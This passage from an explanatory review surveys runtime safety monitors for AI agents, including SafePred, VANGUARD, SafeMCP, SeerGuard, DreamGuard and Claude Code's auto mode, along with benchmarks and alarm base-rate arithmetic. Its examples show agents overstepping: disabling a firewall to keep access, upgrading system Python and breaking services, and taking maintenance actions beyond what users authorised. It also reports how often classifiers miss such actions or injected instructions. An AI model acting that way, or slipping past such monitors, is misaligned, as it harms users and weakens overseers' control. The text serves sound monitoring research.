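The advantage is large on ASSEBench but about one point on the other two benchmarks. R-Judge's runs are shorter, so a monitor has less to keep track of. Without the summary, accuracy on R-Judge dropped to 47.93%. TRACE's Reader learns almost nothing during training, so without the Compressor it is probably close to an untrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 92.39% without a summary, so the drop doesn't mean that the summary holds nearly all the useful information.

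The benefit was clearest on LongSafety, a test of safety in long texts. As the material grew to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's safety rate fell only from about 79% to 76%, while MAGE's fell from about 78% to 55%. MAGE updates a fixed-size set of notes as the run proceeds, so it may discard an early clue before its importance becomes clear. TRACE reads the whole run before compressing anything, so it doesn't have to decide that early which clues to keep.

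The comparison provides little evidence about runtime monitoring because MAGE has to work with what has happened so far, while TRACE has the complete record. Hong and colleagues leave streaming runs to future work. Their tests don't measure how early TRACE would detect a problem, or how often it would raise a false alarm on an unfinished run that later turned out to be harmless.

### What each method needs in use

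| System | Labels for training | Access to model internals | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixGuard | Pass or fail for each run | None | One update of a small network |
| PROACT-Agent | Safe or unsafe for each prefix, from a committee of models | None | One answer from a guard model with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters |
| TRACES | Safe or unsafe for each run | The observer's activations | The observer processes the new step, and a smaller model updates the risk |
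| TRACE | Safe or unsafe for each run | The Compressor's and Reader's internal representations | Two language models, tested only on complete runs |

None of the four needs access to the internals of the agent's model. A company that rents a closed model can use them if it records the agent's actions and the results. For TRACES and TRACE, it must also run the monitoring models itself or use a provider that exposes those models' internal numbers.

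PrefixGuard is by far the lightest, with a neural network of roughly half a million parameters (adjustable numbers). Training took about two to five minutes on three of the benchmarks and up to two hours on TerminalBench. PROACT-Agent's 7-billion-parameter guard took a median of 474 milliseconds per check on a data-centre graphics processor, which adds about nine seconds to a run with 20 tool calls. For inputs of more than 6,000 tokens (word fragments), the median rose to 1.2 seconds. A 1.7-billion-parameter version cut memory use from 15.6 to 4.7 gigabytes and scored only one point lower in F1 on the mixed test, but Jia and colleagues didn't test it on unseen sources.

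Labels may be harder to obtain than computing power. PrefixGuard was trained on 4,000 to 24,000 runs per benchmark, each with an automatic check of the result. Few companies have such a check for everyday requests like "sort out this invoice". Unsafe runs are even rarer in normal work, so PROACT-Agent relies on data sets built for safety research. More of that data helps. When Jia and colleagues raised the share of runs used for training from 60% to 80%, the guard missed 12.7% of unsafe prefixes from unseen sources, down from 15.8%.

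## How does a monitor use a language model to foresee consequences?

A monitor can prompt a language model to predict the result of a proposed action. The model has already learned from manuals, bug reports and forum posts what tends to go wrong after a given command, so it can make forecasts without the recorded runs of similar tasks that ProbGuard and PrefixGuard need. Researchers call a model used this way a world model, because it predicts the state an action will bring about.

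SafePred, which Chen and colleagues released in February 2026, works like this. Their main example is the agent that gets a project running by upgrading the system's Python, and so breaks other services. It could have avoided this by creating a virtual environment, which is a separate copy of Python for that project alone. With invented names for the tool calls, the run is:

`run_project()` → error: wrong Python version → `upgrade_system_python()` → `run_project()` → project works

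A check on the upgrade alone would probably allow it, because the upgrade fixes the error. Nothing on the screen at that point shows the danger, but repairing the damage may require reinstalling the operating system. A guard can predict the problem only if it takes into account that other programs use the same Python.

### How SafePred checks an action

Before the agent starts, a language model reads the organisation's safety documents, extracts the rules and merges duplicates. SafePred adds one general rule, that every action must serve the user's task.

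At each step, the world model receives:

- the current screen, as a text list of its elements
- the candidate action
- the user's task
- the safety rules
- the most recent steps (up to seven in the tests)
- the agent's current plan

In a single answer, it then describes the immediate change and the long-term effect, lists the rules that the action would violate, and suggests an alternative if there are any. The long-term part covers whether the action moves the task forward, creates an obstacle that can't be undone, or leads away from the user's goal. For the Python upgrade, the answer might be:

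| Part of the answer | Content |
|---|---|
| Immediate change | The new Python version is installed and the project runs |
| Long-term effect | System services that need the old version fail, and the change is hard to reverse |
| Violated rule | Don't change system components that the task doesn't require changing |
| Advice | Create a virtual environment and install the new version there |

SafePred converts the violated rules into a risk score r for each candidate action a. The safe candidates are those whose score doesn't exceed a threshold τ:

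A_safe = {a : r(a) ≤ τ}

The agent picks a safe candidate and carries it out. If no candidate is safe, the agent receives the advice, revises its plan and proposes new candidates. SafePred limits the number of attempts, but the published algorithm doesn't specify what happens when the last one fails. In the tests, the agent proposed only one candidate at a time, so SafePred either passed the action or sent it back.

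In one test, the agent was about to run a script with administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would write the placeholder "password" into the command, where logs could later expose it. After the warning, the agent stopped at the password prompt and waited for a person to enter the password.

### One judgement or a chain of simulated steps

SafePred predicts the long-term effect in one judgement. A monitor could instead simulate the run step by step, predicting the next state, guessing what the agent would do there, predicting the result, and so on. Chen and colleagues avoid this because world models usually learn to predict only the next state, so errors accumulate in a longer simulation as each prediction builds on the last. A web page can also change, or an attacker can insert instructions, after the simulation ends.

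The table illustrates how errors compound by showing the chance that a forecast is right at every step, assuming errors are independent. None of the figures are measurements.

| Accuracy of each step | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

At 90% accuracy per step, a five-step forecast is entirely right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Each step involves two guesses, one about the agent's action and one about its result. If each guess is right 90% of the time, a step is right 81% of the time, and all five steps are right only 35% of the time.

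Real forecasts can do better than this if their errors cluster in a few difficult runs, because more of the other forecasts will then be right from start to finish. A partly wrong forecast can also be useful. For example, a simulation that gets a file's name wrong may still show the agent sending the file outside the company.

A single direct judgement avoids compounding errors across steps, but it is still a guess about the distant future, and its assumptions are hidden. If a simulation predicts that the agent will open a payment page next, the monitor can soon check whether it does, but it may be unable to check a warning that "services will fail" until they fail. Direct judgement suits the Python upgrade, where the damage follows from how the operating system works, whatever the agent does next, better than it suits an attack spread over several turns, where the harm depends on a particular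 series of later actions.

*Speculative Safety Honeypot* (ICML 2026) proposes step-by-step simulation for such attacks. In the background, small language models simulate what the agent might do next and build a tree of possible continuations. When the agent takes a real action, the system removes the branches that don't match it. For example, a tree with three options at each of three steps contains 27 paths. If the agent's first real action matches one of the options, nine paths remain, which the small models could then extend.

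Existing detectors can evaluate the whole tree, so their verdict doesn't depend on one predicted path. According to the paper, this gives earlier warnings, and pruning reduces false alarms. However, pruning can't undo an intervention already triggered by a branch the agent would never have followed. The tree also gives no warning of an attack that the small models don't predict.

### How much depends on the predictor

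Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with six world models on 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. Some tasks contain hidden hostile instructions, and in others the agent may cause harm through its own mistakes. GPT-4o was the agent in every test.

| World model | Tasks without a violation | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 22% |
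| Qwen3-Max | 99% | 35% | 34% |
| SafePred-8B | 94% | 23% | 23% |
| Range across all six | 92–99% | 19–38% | 19–38% |

Violations fell with every world model, but task completion depended heavily on which one the guard used. With the worst, the agent finished 19% of its tasks, fewer than with no guard. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results to open models without extra training, which often misclassified reasonable exploration as dangerous.

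SafePred-8B is a small model trained on 1,417 examples to imitate the forecasts of larger ones. The agent committed violations in six tasks with SafePred-8B and in one with Qwen3-Max, though the paper describes their safety as comparable. The training examples and the test tasks both came from OS-Harm, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar tasks. SafePred-8B's average latency was only 9% lower than Qwen3-Max's.

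The evidence for the long-term forecast comes from very few cases. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the 100 tasks as long-term risks, such as insecure code or changed file permissions. The agent committed violations in three of these 44 tasks without a guard, in none with the full version of SafePred, and in three with SafePred when the long-term forecast was removed. Removing the forecast also reduced the number of completed tasks, but only from 11 to 10. The paper reports a larger drop, from 35% to 22.7%, because it uses the completion rate for all 100 tasks as the starting figure. Its separate results for short-term and long-term risks imply a starting rate of 25% for these 44.

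SafePred had fewer violations than the reactive guards in the same tests. However, Zhao and colleagues found that relying more on forecasts doesn't consistently make agents safer.

### Training the forecast and the verdict together

A forecast can be accurate but useless for judging safety. "The agent will run the project and report success" is true of the Python upgrade, but leaves out the broken services. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains one model, VANGUARD, to write forecasts that lead to correct verdicts.

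Their own example resembles the Python upgrade. For a video game project, an agent sets up lighting software that needs a particular graphics driver. Much later, the agent plans to install a newer driver to train an AI model, but that driver would break the lighting software. The guard has to connect the new driver with a job the agent has already finished.

VANGUARD first writes a short factual summary of what the agent is likely to do next, without judging it. It then reads the run so far together with this summary and outputs "safe", "potentially unsafe" or "unsafe". It stops the run only if the output is "unsafe".

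The training data consist of 75,180 prefixes from simulated runs in which language models played both the agent and its tools. GPT-5.5 labelled each prefix and summarised what happened afterwards. During training, VANGUARD wrote eight forecasts for each prefix and eight verdicts for each forecast. The reward for a forecast was:

reward = (1 − λ) × similarity to what happened + λ × average score of its verdicts

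Xiong and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives similarity and verdict scores equal weight. Suppose one forecast has a similarity of 0.9 and leads to verdicts that score 0.4 on average, while another has a similarity of 0.7 and leads to verdicts that score 0.9. Their combined scores are 0.65 and 0.80, so training favours the second forecast, which is less faithful but more useful.

The table shows the share of test runs with Qwen3-32B as the agent that ended in a successful attack or other unsafe behaviour. "Best other guard" is the lowest figure among six other guards, none of which forecasts later steps.

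| Benchmark | No guard | Best other guard | VANGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
| AgentLAB | 28.8% | 12.3% | 8.8% |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2% | 32.3% | 7.5% |

The paper's headline figure is VANGUARD's improvement of 15.9 percentage points over the average of the other defences. Its improvement over the best of them is 0.8 to 3.5 points on three benchmarks and 24.8 points on LPS-Bench, which tests planning where harm may come late. One would expect this pattern if forecasting helps most with delayed harm.

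But Xiong and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary work only in AgentDojo, where the agent completed 68% of 97 harmless tasks both with VANGUARD and without a guard. A guard that stopped every run would score perfectly on the other three benchmarks, so the impressive LPS-Bench result does not measure false alarms.

They also tested how much the forecasts contribute, using every benchmark except Agent-SafetyBench:

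| Version | Unsafe runs, average of three benchmarks | Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| VANGUARD | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| No forecast written during the run | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| No forecasting in training | 14.9% | 52.6% |
| True continuation supplied instead of a forecast | 5.2% | 68.0% |

Forecasting improved both safety and task completion. With VANGUARD's own forecasts, 7.2% of runs were unsafe, compared with 5.2% when it received a summary of what really happened next. Better forecasts would therefore remove only about two percentage points, and most of the remaining unsafe runs must result from the verdicts or from how the guard acts on them. Rewarding forecasts only for similarity cut completion to 35.1%, and rewarding them only for usefulness cut it to 39.2%. Xiong and colleagues trained and tested each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

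The forecasts were much less effective early in a run. When VANGUARD could read only the first quarter, an average of 28.0% of runs across the three benchmarks were unsafe, compared with 43.2% without a guard.

### Removing dangerous tools

A guard can also use a forecast to limit what the agent can do next. In *SafeMCP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built such a guard for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The guard runs on the server that provides the tools, so it can change the list of tools the agent receives.

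In one example, an agent logs in as an administrator to complete a job and then disables the firewall to keep its access. If the tool for disabling the firewall is missing from its list, the agent can still finish the job by opening only the port it needs.

When the agent proposes a call, SafeMCP predicts the resulting state and puts it in one of three classes:

| Predicted state | Meaning | Response |
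|---|---|---|
| Safe | No available tool can cause serious harm from here | Allow the call |
| Critical | Nothing has gone wrong, but at least one tool could now cause serious harm | Allow the call and remove the dangerous tools from the next list |
| Unsafe | Serious harm has occurred or can't be avoided | Block the call |

The administrator login is critical, so SafeMCP would allow it and then hide the firewall tool. SafeMCP predicts only one state ahead, but it also identifies which tools would be dangerous in that state.

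Blocking can stop dangerous actions that the tool filter misses. In one test case, the filter failed to detect that a search for a guest had returned an ambiguous result. The agent then tried to email sensitive access records to the wrong person, and SafeMCP blocked the email.

Wang, Ren and colleagues also give a proof that a safe set of tools always exists unless disaster is already certain. The proof assumes that whenever disaster isn't certain, at least one action carries no risk of it, but their definitions don't guarantee this. For example, if an agent has two tools and each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, disaster isn't certain, but neither tool is free of risk. The proof works if every action has a single, certain outcome.

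The guard's model started as Qwen3-8B. In the first stage of training, it learned to predict the results of tool calls and to identify unsafe later steps. It then trained on the safety classes and the choice of tools to remove. On ToolEmu, which has 144 tasks with risks such as vague instructions, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's safety rate from 42% to 99%, while its rate of useful results fell from 25% to 22%. Without the first stage, the safety rate of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller agent, was 80% instead of 98%. This difference can't be attributed to prediction alone, because the first stage also taught the model to recognize unsafe steps.

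The training runs used tools from ToolEmu, although the test tasks were separate. On Agent-SafetyBench, whose environments were new to the model, SafeMCP raised the average safety score from 31.2% to 77.6%. This test gives a better idea of performance with unfamiliar tools.

SafeMCP also cut the estimated cost of all model calls in the ToolEmu runs from $2.42 to $1.50, because the agent made 382 calls instead of 584. The guard cost about two cents. Some of the saving may come from runs that ended without finishing the task.

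### Predicting the next phone screen

Agents that operate a phone can spend money or delete data with one tap. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) first refuses openly harmful requests. Then, before each action, it gives a world model a screenshot and the proposed action. The model describes the screen that the action would produce and judges whether the action is safe.

SeerGuard describes the predicted screen in words because the safety check depends on what will open, such as a payment page, and not on exactly how it will look. Generating an image would also take much more computation. SeerGuard predicts only the next screen, so it is close to an ordinary check before execution, with a prediction of the action's result added.

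SeerGuard's model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen. The same base model without this training scored 70.2%, people scored 83.2%, and random guessing would score about 50%.

Better prediction doesn't guarantee better safety judgements. Another model, MobileWorld, started from the same base model as SeerGuard's but was trained only to predict what happens on a phone. Its accuracy on the next-screen questions was 71.4%, slightly higher than the base model's, but its F1 for detecting unsafe runs was 59.4%, compared with the base model's 66.7%. SeerGuard's model, which was trained on both prediction and safety, reached an F1 of 72.3%. However, its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged 41 of the 102 safe runs in the test, or 40%.

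One of SeerGuard's training examples shows how a correct forecast can lead to a questionable verdict. The user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt, the agent taps the checkout button, and the predicted result is that the payment page opens. The label is "unsafe", on the grounds that the payment is unauthorised. Many users would think that asking for the T-shirt authorised the agent at least to open that page.

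Yu and colleagues also tested SeerGuard with live agents on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. They report weighted scores that combine safety with usefulness. Solving for the underlying rates gives approximately:

| Agent | High-risk tasks carried out, without → with SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks completed, without → with SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% |
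| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% |

SeerGuard prevented about two-thirds of the dangerous completions, but the two stronger agents also lost about a quarter of their harmless completions. That loss might be acceptable on a phone with access to a bank account, but it would be irritating on one used mostly to set reminders.

### Forecasting without writing text

Writing a forecast takes time. SeerGuard needs about 1.7 seconds per step, and SafePred with Qwen3-Max roughly tripled the average latency of the agent it guarded. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written forecast with a small recurrent network. Like PrefixGuard's network, it keeps a fixed-size list of numbers as its memory of the run. Its average delay is 25 milliseconds per call.

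Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it. Before each action runs, DreamGuard predicts how its stored numbers will change. It uses the predicted state to calculate two scores, which estimate whether the action is itself hazardous and whether the run is heading towards a hazard.

The network first trains on recorded runs to predict a numerical summary of each tool's result, then trains on safety labels. For the second score, the training target d steps before the first hazardous action is

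target = exp(−(d − 1)/ρ)

up to a maximum number of steps, and 0 before that. The constant ρ controls how quickly the target shrinks with distance. If ρ is 2, the targets for the three steps before the hazard are 0.37, 0.61 and 1. The network therefore learns to raise its score gradually as the public link gets closer.

DreamGuard combines the hazard score with a long-running average and a recent average of the second score. If all the weights are 1, the formula is:

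S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Three weak signals of 0.3 would give a combined score of 0.66, so signals too weak to trigger an alarm individually can still add up. A high hazard score blocks the action, and a high combined score puts it on hold. DreamGuard sets both thresholds using safe runs, much as PrefixGuard uses successful ones.

In tests on runs with delayed harm, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe runs, but this figure is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Lin and colleagues also report that a live agent retained 90.38% of its usefulness and had a safety rate of 72.92%, so more than a quarter of the cases were still unsafe.

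DreamGuard's speed also means that the agent gets less guidance. SafePred can explain that an upgrade will break other services and suggest a virtual environment, whereas DreamGuard produces only scores and a decision to pass, hold or block. An agent that receives a refusal without an explanation has to work out what was wrong with its plan.

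## How accurate are monitors before a run ends, in tests and in use?

Most reported scores come from the teams that built the monitors, often on tests they designed themselves. Two benchmarks from 2026 compare many existing models and guards on the same cases. Anthropic and OpenAI have described the monitors they run on agents in use, though Anthropic has published far more data.

### Faults planted in working runs

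*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 guards on unfinished runs. Thirteen were general language models instructed to act as guards, and seven were specialised safety products or models.

The test cases in TraceSafe-Bench began as runs in which an agent had finished a tool-use task without an error. For each step, a program checked whether a particular fault could plausibly occur there and, if so, inserted it into the record and cut the run off at that point. The guard therefore has to judge an action that the agent has proposed but not carried out. The benchmark has more than 1,000 cases, with about 90 for each of 12 kinds of fault and a set of unedited runs for comparison.

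Five of the 12 kinds of problem in TraceSafe-Bench concern security or privacy, such as hostile instructions in a tool's result or an agent sending a secret access key to a weather service. The other seven are mostly errors that could make a task fail, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, so an overall score on the benchmark doesn't measure safety violations alone.

Chen and colleagues first asked the guards only whether each run was safe. In a separate test, the guards had to choose between "safe" and four broad groups of fault, and an answer counted as correct only if it named the right group.

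| Guard | Question | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (general) | Safe or unsafe | 88% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B (general) | Safe, or which group of fault | 83% | 16% |
| GPT-5 mini (general) | Safe or unsafe | 92% | 83% |
| GPT-5 mini (general) | Safe, or which group of fault | 10% | 13% |
| Llama3-8B-Guard (specialised) | Safe or unsafe | 14% | 2% |
| Granite3.3-8B (specialised) | Safe or unsafe | 7% | 1% |

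The detection rates here are simple averages over the 12 kinds of fault. The paper's averages differ by several points for some guards, apparently because they include the harmless runs as a thirteenth category.

When asked whether a run was safe or unsafe, the two general models flagged almost everything and the two specialised guards passed almost everything. When the question instead offered a choice of faults, Qwen3-14B became the best guard in the whole test, but GPT-5 mini missed nine faults in ten. A company that changes the question it asks its monitor therefore has to measure accuracy again, using plenty of harmless runs. Qwen3-14B's false-alarm rate of 16% is consistent with 13 false alarms in 81 harmless runs, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 25%.

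Chen and colleagues conclude that a guard's ability to read structured data matters more than its safety training. Guards' scores on TraceSafe-Bench had a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, with their scores on a test of spotting invented claims in text written from structured data. The correlation was 0.63 with coding ability and only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. An agent's record consists largely of tool definitions and nested data fields, which a guard has to interpret before it can detect anything wrong.

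The paper also concludes that a model's design matters more than its size, and that general models do better than specialised guards. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters did not improve steadily with size. The evidence that general models do better is weaker. On the safe-or-unsafe question, the average of a model's accuracy on faulty runs and its accuracy on harmless runs was 53% to 58% for specialised guards and 48% to 59% for general models, where guessing would score 50%. Four Qwen3 models reached 74% to 84% when they could choose between groups of fault, but every other general model stayed below 60%. The paper gives no results for specialised guards on that question, since some of them accept only their own fixed categories.

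Chen and colleagues also conclude that longer runs don't make detection harder, since accuracy was higher on runs of 15 or more steps than on runs of five. They suggest that tool definitions make up most of the text of a short run, while a long run contains more of what the agent did. But the models were also best at detecting faults near the end of the record, where the editing method often puts them. The result therefore doesn't show that a guard can connect a late action with a fact from twenty steps earlier, which is closer to what LatentRiskBench tests.

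### Mistakes without an attacker

*HINTBench* covers failures that happen even though nobody attacks the agent and all its tools work as described. For example, an agent asked to compare hotels books one, or an agent rescheduling a meeting sends private notes to the wrong contact. The benchmark leaves out errors without serious consequences, so its scores concern safety. It contains 596 runs, averaging 24 steps each.

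The main tests use completed runs. The table uses F1 scores to compare Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model at judging whole runs, with people trained on the same guidelines.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the run was unsafe | 80% | 91% |
| Locate the risky steps | 59% | 90% |
| Locate them and name one of 5 types of mistake | 46% | 82% |
| Locate them and name one of 12 subtypes | 36% | 73% |

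Even the 59% comes from lenient scoring, which counts an answer as correct if it is within three steps of the right one. This seven-step window covers more than a quarter of an average run. An auditor can still use such an answer, but a guard that acts three steps late may act after the booking is made.

A further test uses unfinished runs. The researchers cut 400 unsafe runs just after the first risky action and mixed them with 400 harmless prefixes. The reported accuracy and F1 scores imply the following rates:

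| Model | Complete runs: unsafe detected | Complete runs: safe flagged | Unfinished runs: unsafe detected | Unfinished runs: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 24% | 40% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 40% | 45% | 13% |

Both models missed more than half of the unsafe runs at the point where a guard would have to act. Part of the drop in detection came from the models raising fewer alarms overall, since false alarms fell too. But they also became worse at telling safe runs from unsafe ones. The average of their accuracy on the two kinds fell from 82% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 73% to 66% for GPT-5.5. A complete run often contains evidence that comes too late for prevention, such as a supplier's complaint that no money has arrived.

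More deliberation didn't help. On complete runs, GPT-5.5 scored an F1 of 73% at its low reasoning setting and 69% at its high one.

The specialised guards did badly in opposite ways. AgentDoG-Qwen-7B, a model made for diagnosing agent runs, classified about 73% of the completed runs correctly. A monitor that flagged every run would have scored about 75%, because three-quarters of the runs were unsafe. AgentDoG wrongly flagged 126 of the 136 safe runs. Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms but detected only 5 of the 400 unsafe runs, although a version of it had an F1 of 91% in PROACT-Agent's easier test. *HINTBench* tested each guard with its standard prompt, so some might do better after adaptation.

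### From scores to alarms

Unsafe runs make up half or more of the cases in many tests, but they are usually rare in ordinary work. When they are rare, a monitor with the same recall and false-alarm rate has lower precision, meaning that fewer of its alarms are correct. Suppose 1% of an agent's 10,000 runs are unsafe, and a monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It catches 80 of the 100 unsafe runs and flags 990 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only 7.5% of its 1,070 alarms are correct. At three minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 54 hours to check them all, or 40 minutes for each unsafe run found.

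In general, if π is the share of runs that are unsafe, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to the same monitor with different shares of unsafe runs.

| Unsafe runs | Correct alarms in 10,000 runs | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

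On a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, this monitor would have a precision of 89%. If only 1% of runs were unsafe, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.8%, with no loss of recall, for half of its alarms to be correct. PrefixGuard's false-alarm rate of about 10% is easier to accept because PrefixGuard forecasts task failure, which is common on its benchmarks.

False alarms also add up when a monitor judges every step. With a 1% chance per safe step and independent errors, the share of safe 50-step runs with at least one false alarm is

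1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%

To keep the share of runs with false alarms at 10%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of steps. In practice, errors tend to cluster, so the share would be lower than the formula gives. For example, a single oddly named folder might set off ten false alarms in one run rather than one in each of ten runs.

### What test scores leave out

A test score measures agreement with the test's labels, and language models wrote many of those labels, including the ones for PROACT-Agent. If the labelling models and the monitor make the same mistakes, the test counts those mistakes as correct. Lin and colleagues point out that most benchmarks also label only whole runs, so a monitor can get full credit for an alarm that comes after the harm. To measure timing, they had a language model label each step in four existing benchmarks, and two people independently reviewed the labels.

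Benchmarks labeled by people can leave out disputed runs, which a monitor in use still has to judge. Three reviewers decided which candidate runs to accept for *HINTBench*, and any two of them agreed about 81% of the time. The benchmark includes only runs that all three accepted, which makes its labels more reliable.

A monitor's old score may also no longer apply after the agent changes. If a company merged the invoice agent's tools for selecting a payee and paying, PROACT-Agent would detect a wrong payee only after the payment. Its score on recorded runs would stay the same, because selecting and paying are still separate steps in those runs.

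Rare events are difficult to measure even in a company's own records. In the example of 10,000 runs, the company can read all 1,070 alarms and learn that 80 were correct. The 20 violations that the monitor missed are among the 8,930 runs without an alarm. If the company checks 500 of these runs at random, it will find about one missed violation on average and may well find none. It would then know the monitor's precision but have little idea of its recall.

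### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode is a guard in everyday use. Normally, the agent asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a language model that Anthropic calls a classifier decides instead whether an action can go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions before they run, but file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without it.

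The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. As a reactive guard, it judges one action at a time, using the earlier calls as context. A fast first stage outputs only "block" or "allow". If the output is "block", a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 actions by Anthropic staff) | Dangerous actions missed (52 from real sessions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
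|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The 17% is about nine actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

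These rates are per action, not per run. If errors were independent, a false-block rate of 0.4% per action would mean that about 18% of safe runs with 50 checked actions included a false block. Anthropic doesn't say how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, auto mode would correctly block about 8 of every 10,000 actions and wrongly block about 40. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and can try another approach.

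In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's classifier with human approval. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, during which a dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts.

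The comparison gives good reason to doubt that people catch many harmful commands when they approve commands all day. But the testers worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own projects at risk. The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment, so readers can't weigh the harmful commands it caught against its false alarms.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, using a language model to grade the harm. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

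### Outside tests of auto mode

Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic, which published the results itself. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding runs. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic had seen some of them beforehand, but the classifier also improved on a separate set that Anthropic hadn't seen.

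Trajectory Labs tested three recent Claude models in auto mode against hostile instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded. The test mainly measured how well the models themselves resist attacks, rather than how well the classifier works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode. The ten repetitions of a scenario also aren't independent, so 720 overstates the sample size. If each scenario counts once, zero successes in 72 is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4%.

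The same test gives clearer evidence about a competing guard, the Auto-review mode of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access, and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version, which could change the result. In response to the figures for Claude, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) asked for "more independent confirmation".

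BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results from an independent stress test. The test used 128 requests for maintenance work, such as deleting old branches or cancelling jobs, and many of them left the target or the permitted scope unclear. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, carried out or attempted 253 actions. Claude Opus judged which actions went too far, and people checked its judgments.

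| | Actions that went too far | Missed | Acceptable actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |
| Actions that reached the classifier | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |

The difference between the two rows shows that 51 of the 115 misses were actions the classifier never checked, so improving the classifier would not have prevented them. Even among the actions it did check, it missed 70%, about four times Anthropic's 17%.

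The two figures come from very different cases. Anthropic's 52 actions had each been rejected by an employee or flagged later. The stress test concentrated on unclear requests, where reasonable people may disagree about what the user authorised. It also predates the newer models in Anthropic's August tests. The 81% is therefore not an estimate for everyday use, but it shows how much a miss rate depends on which cases count as dangerous.

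### Commands with the same text and different effects

Some errors come from missing information, so better judgement will not remove them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, a common command for deleting old build files and recompiling a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, which is only temporary files in one project but the source code and the project's history in another.

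Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind and paired each with a harmless task that has the same request and command. Their guard, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace and runs the command there. A language model then reads a short report of what the command changed, and the system either keeps the result or restores the snapshot.

With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked about 1% of the matching harmless tasks. The gap was smaller on SABER, a larger set of 682 coding tasks with various kinds of harm, where the rates were 6.7% for Caper and 14.8% to 21.2% for the existing systems. One of the six systems was Claude Code's auto mode with GPT-5.6-luna as its classifier, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of Anthropic's own classifier.

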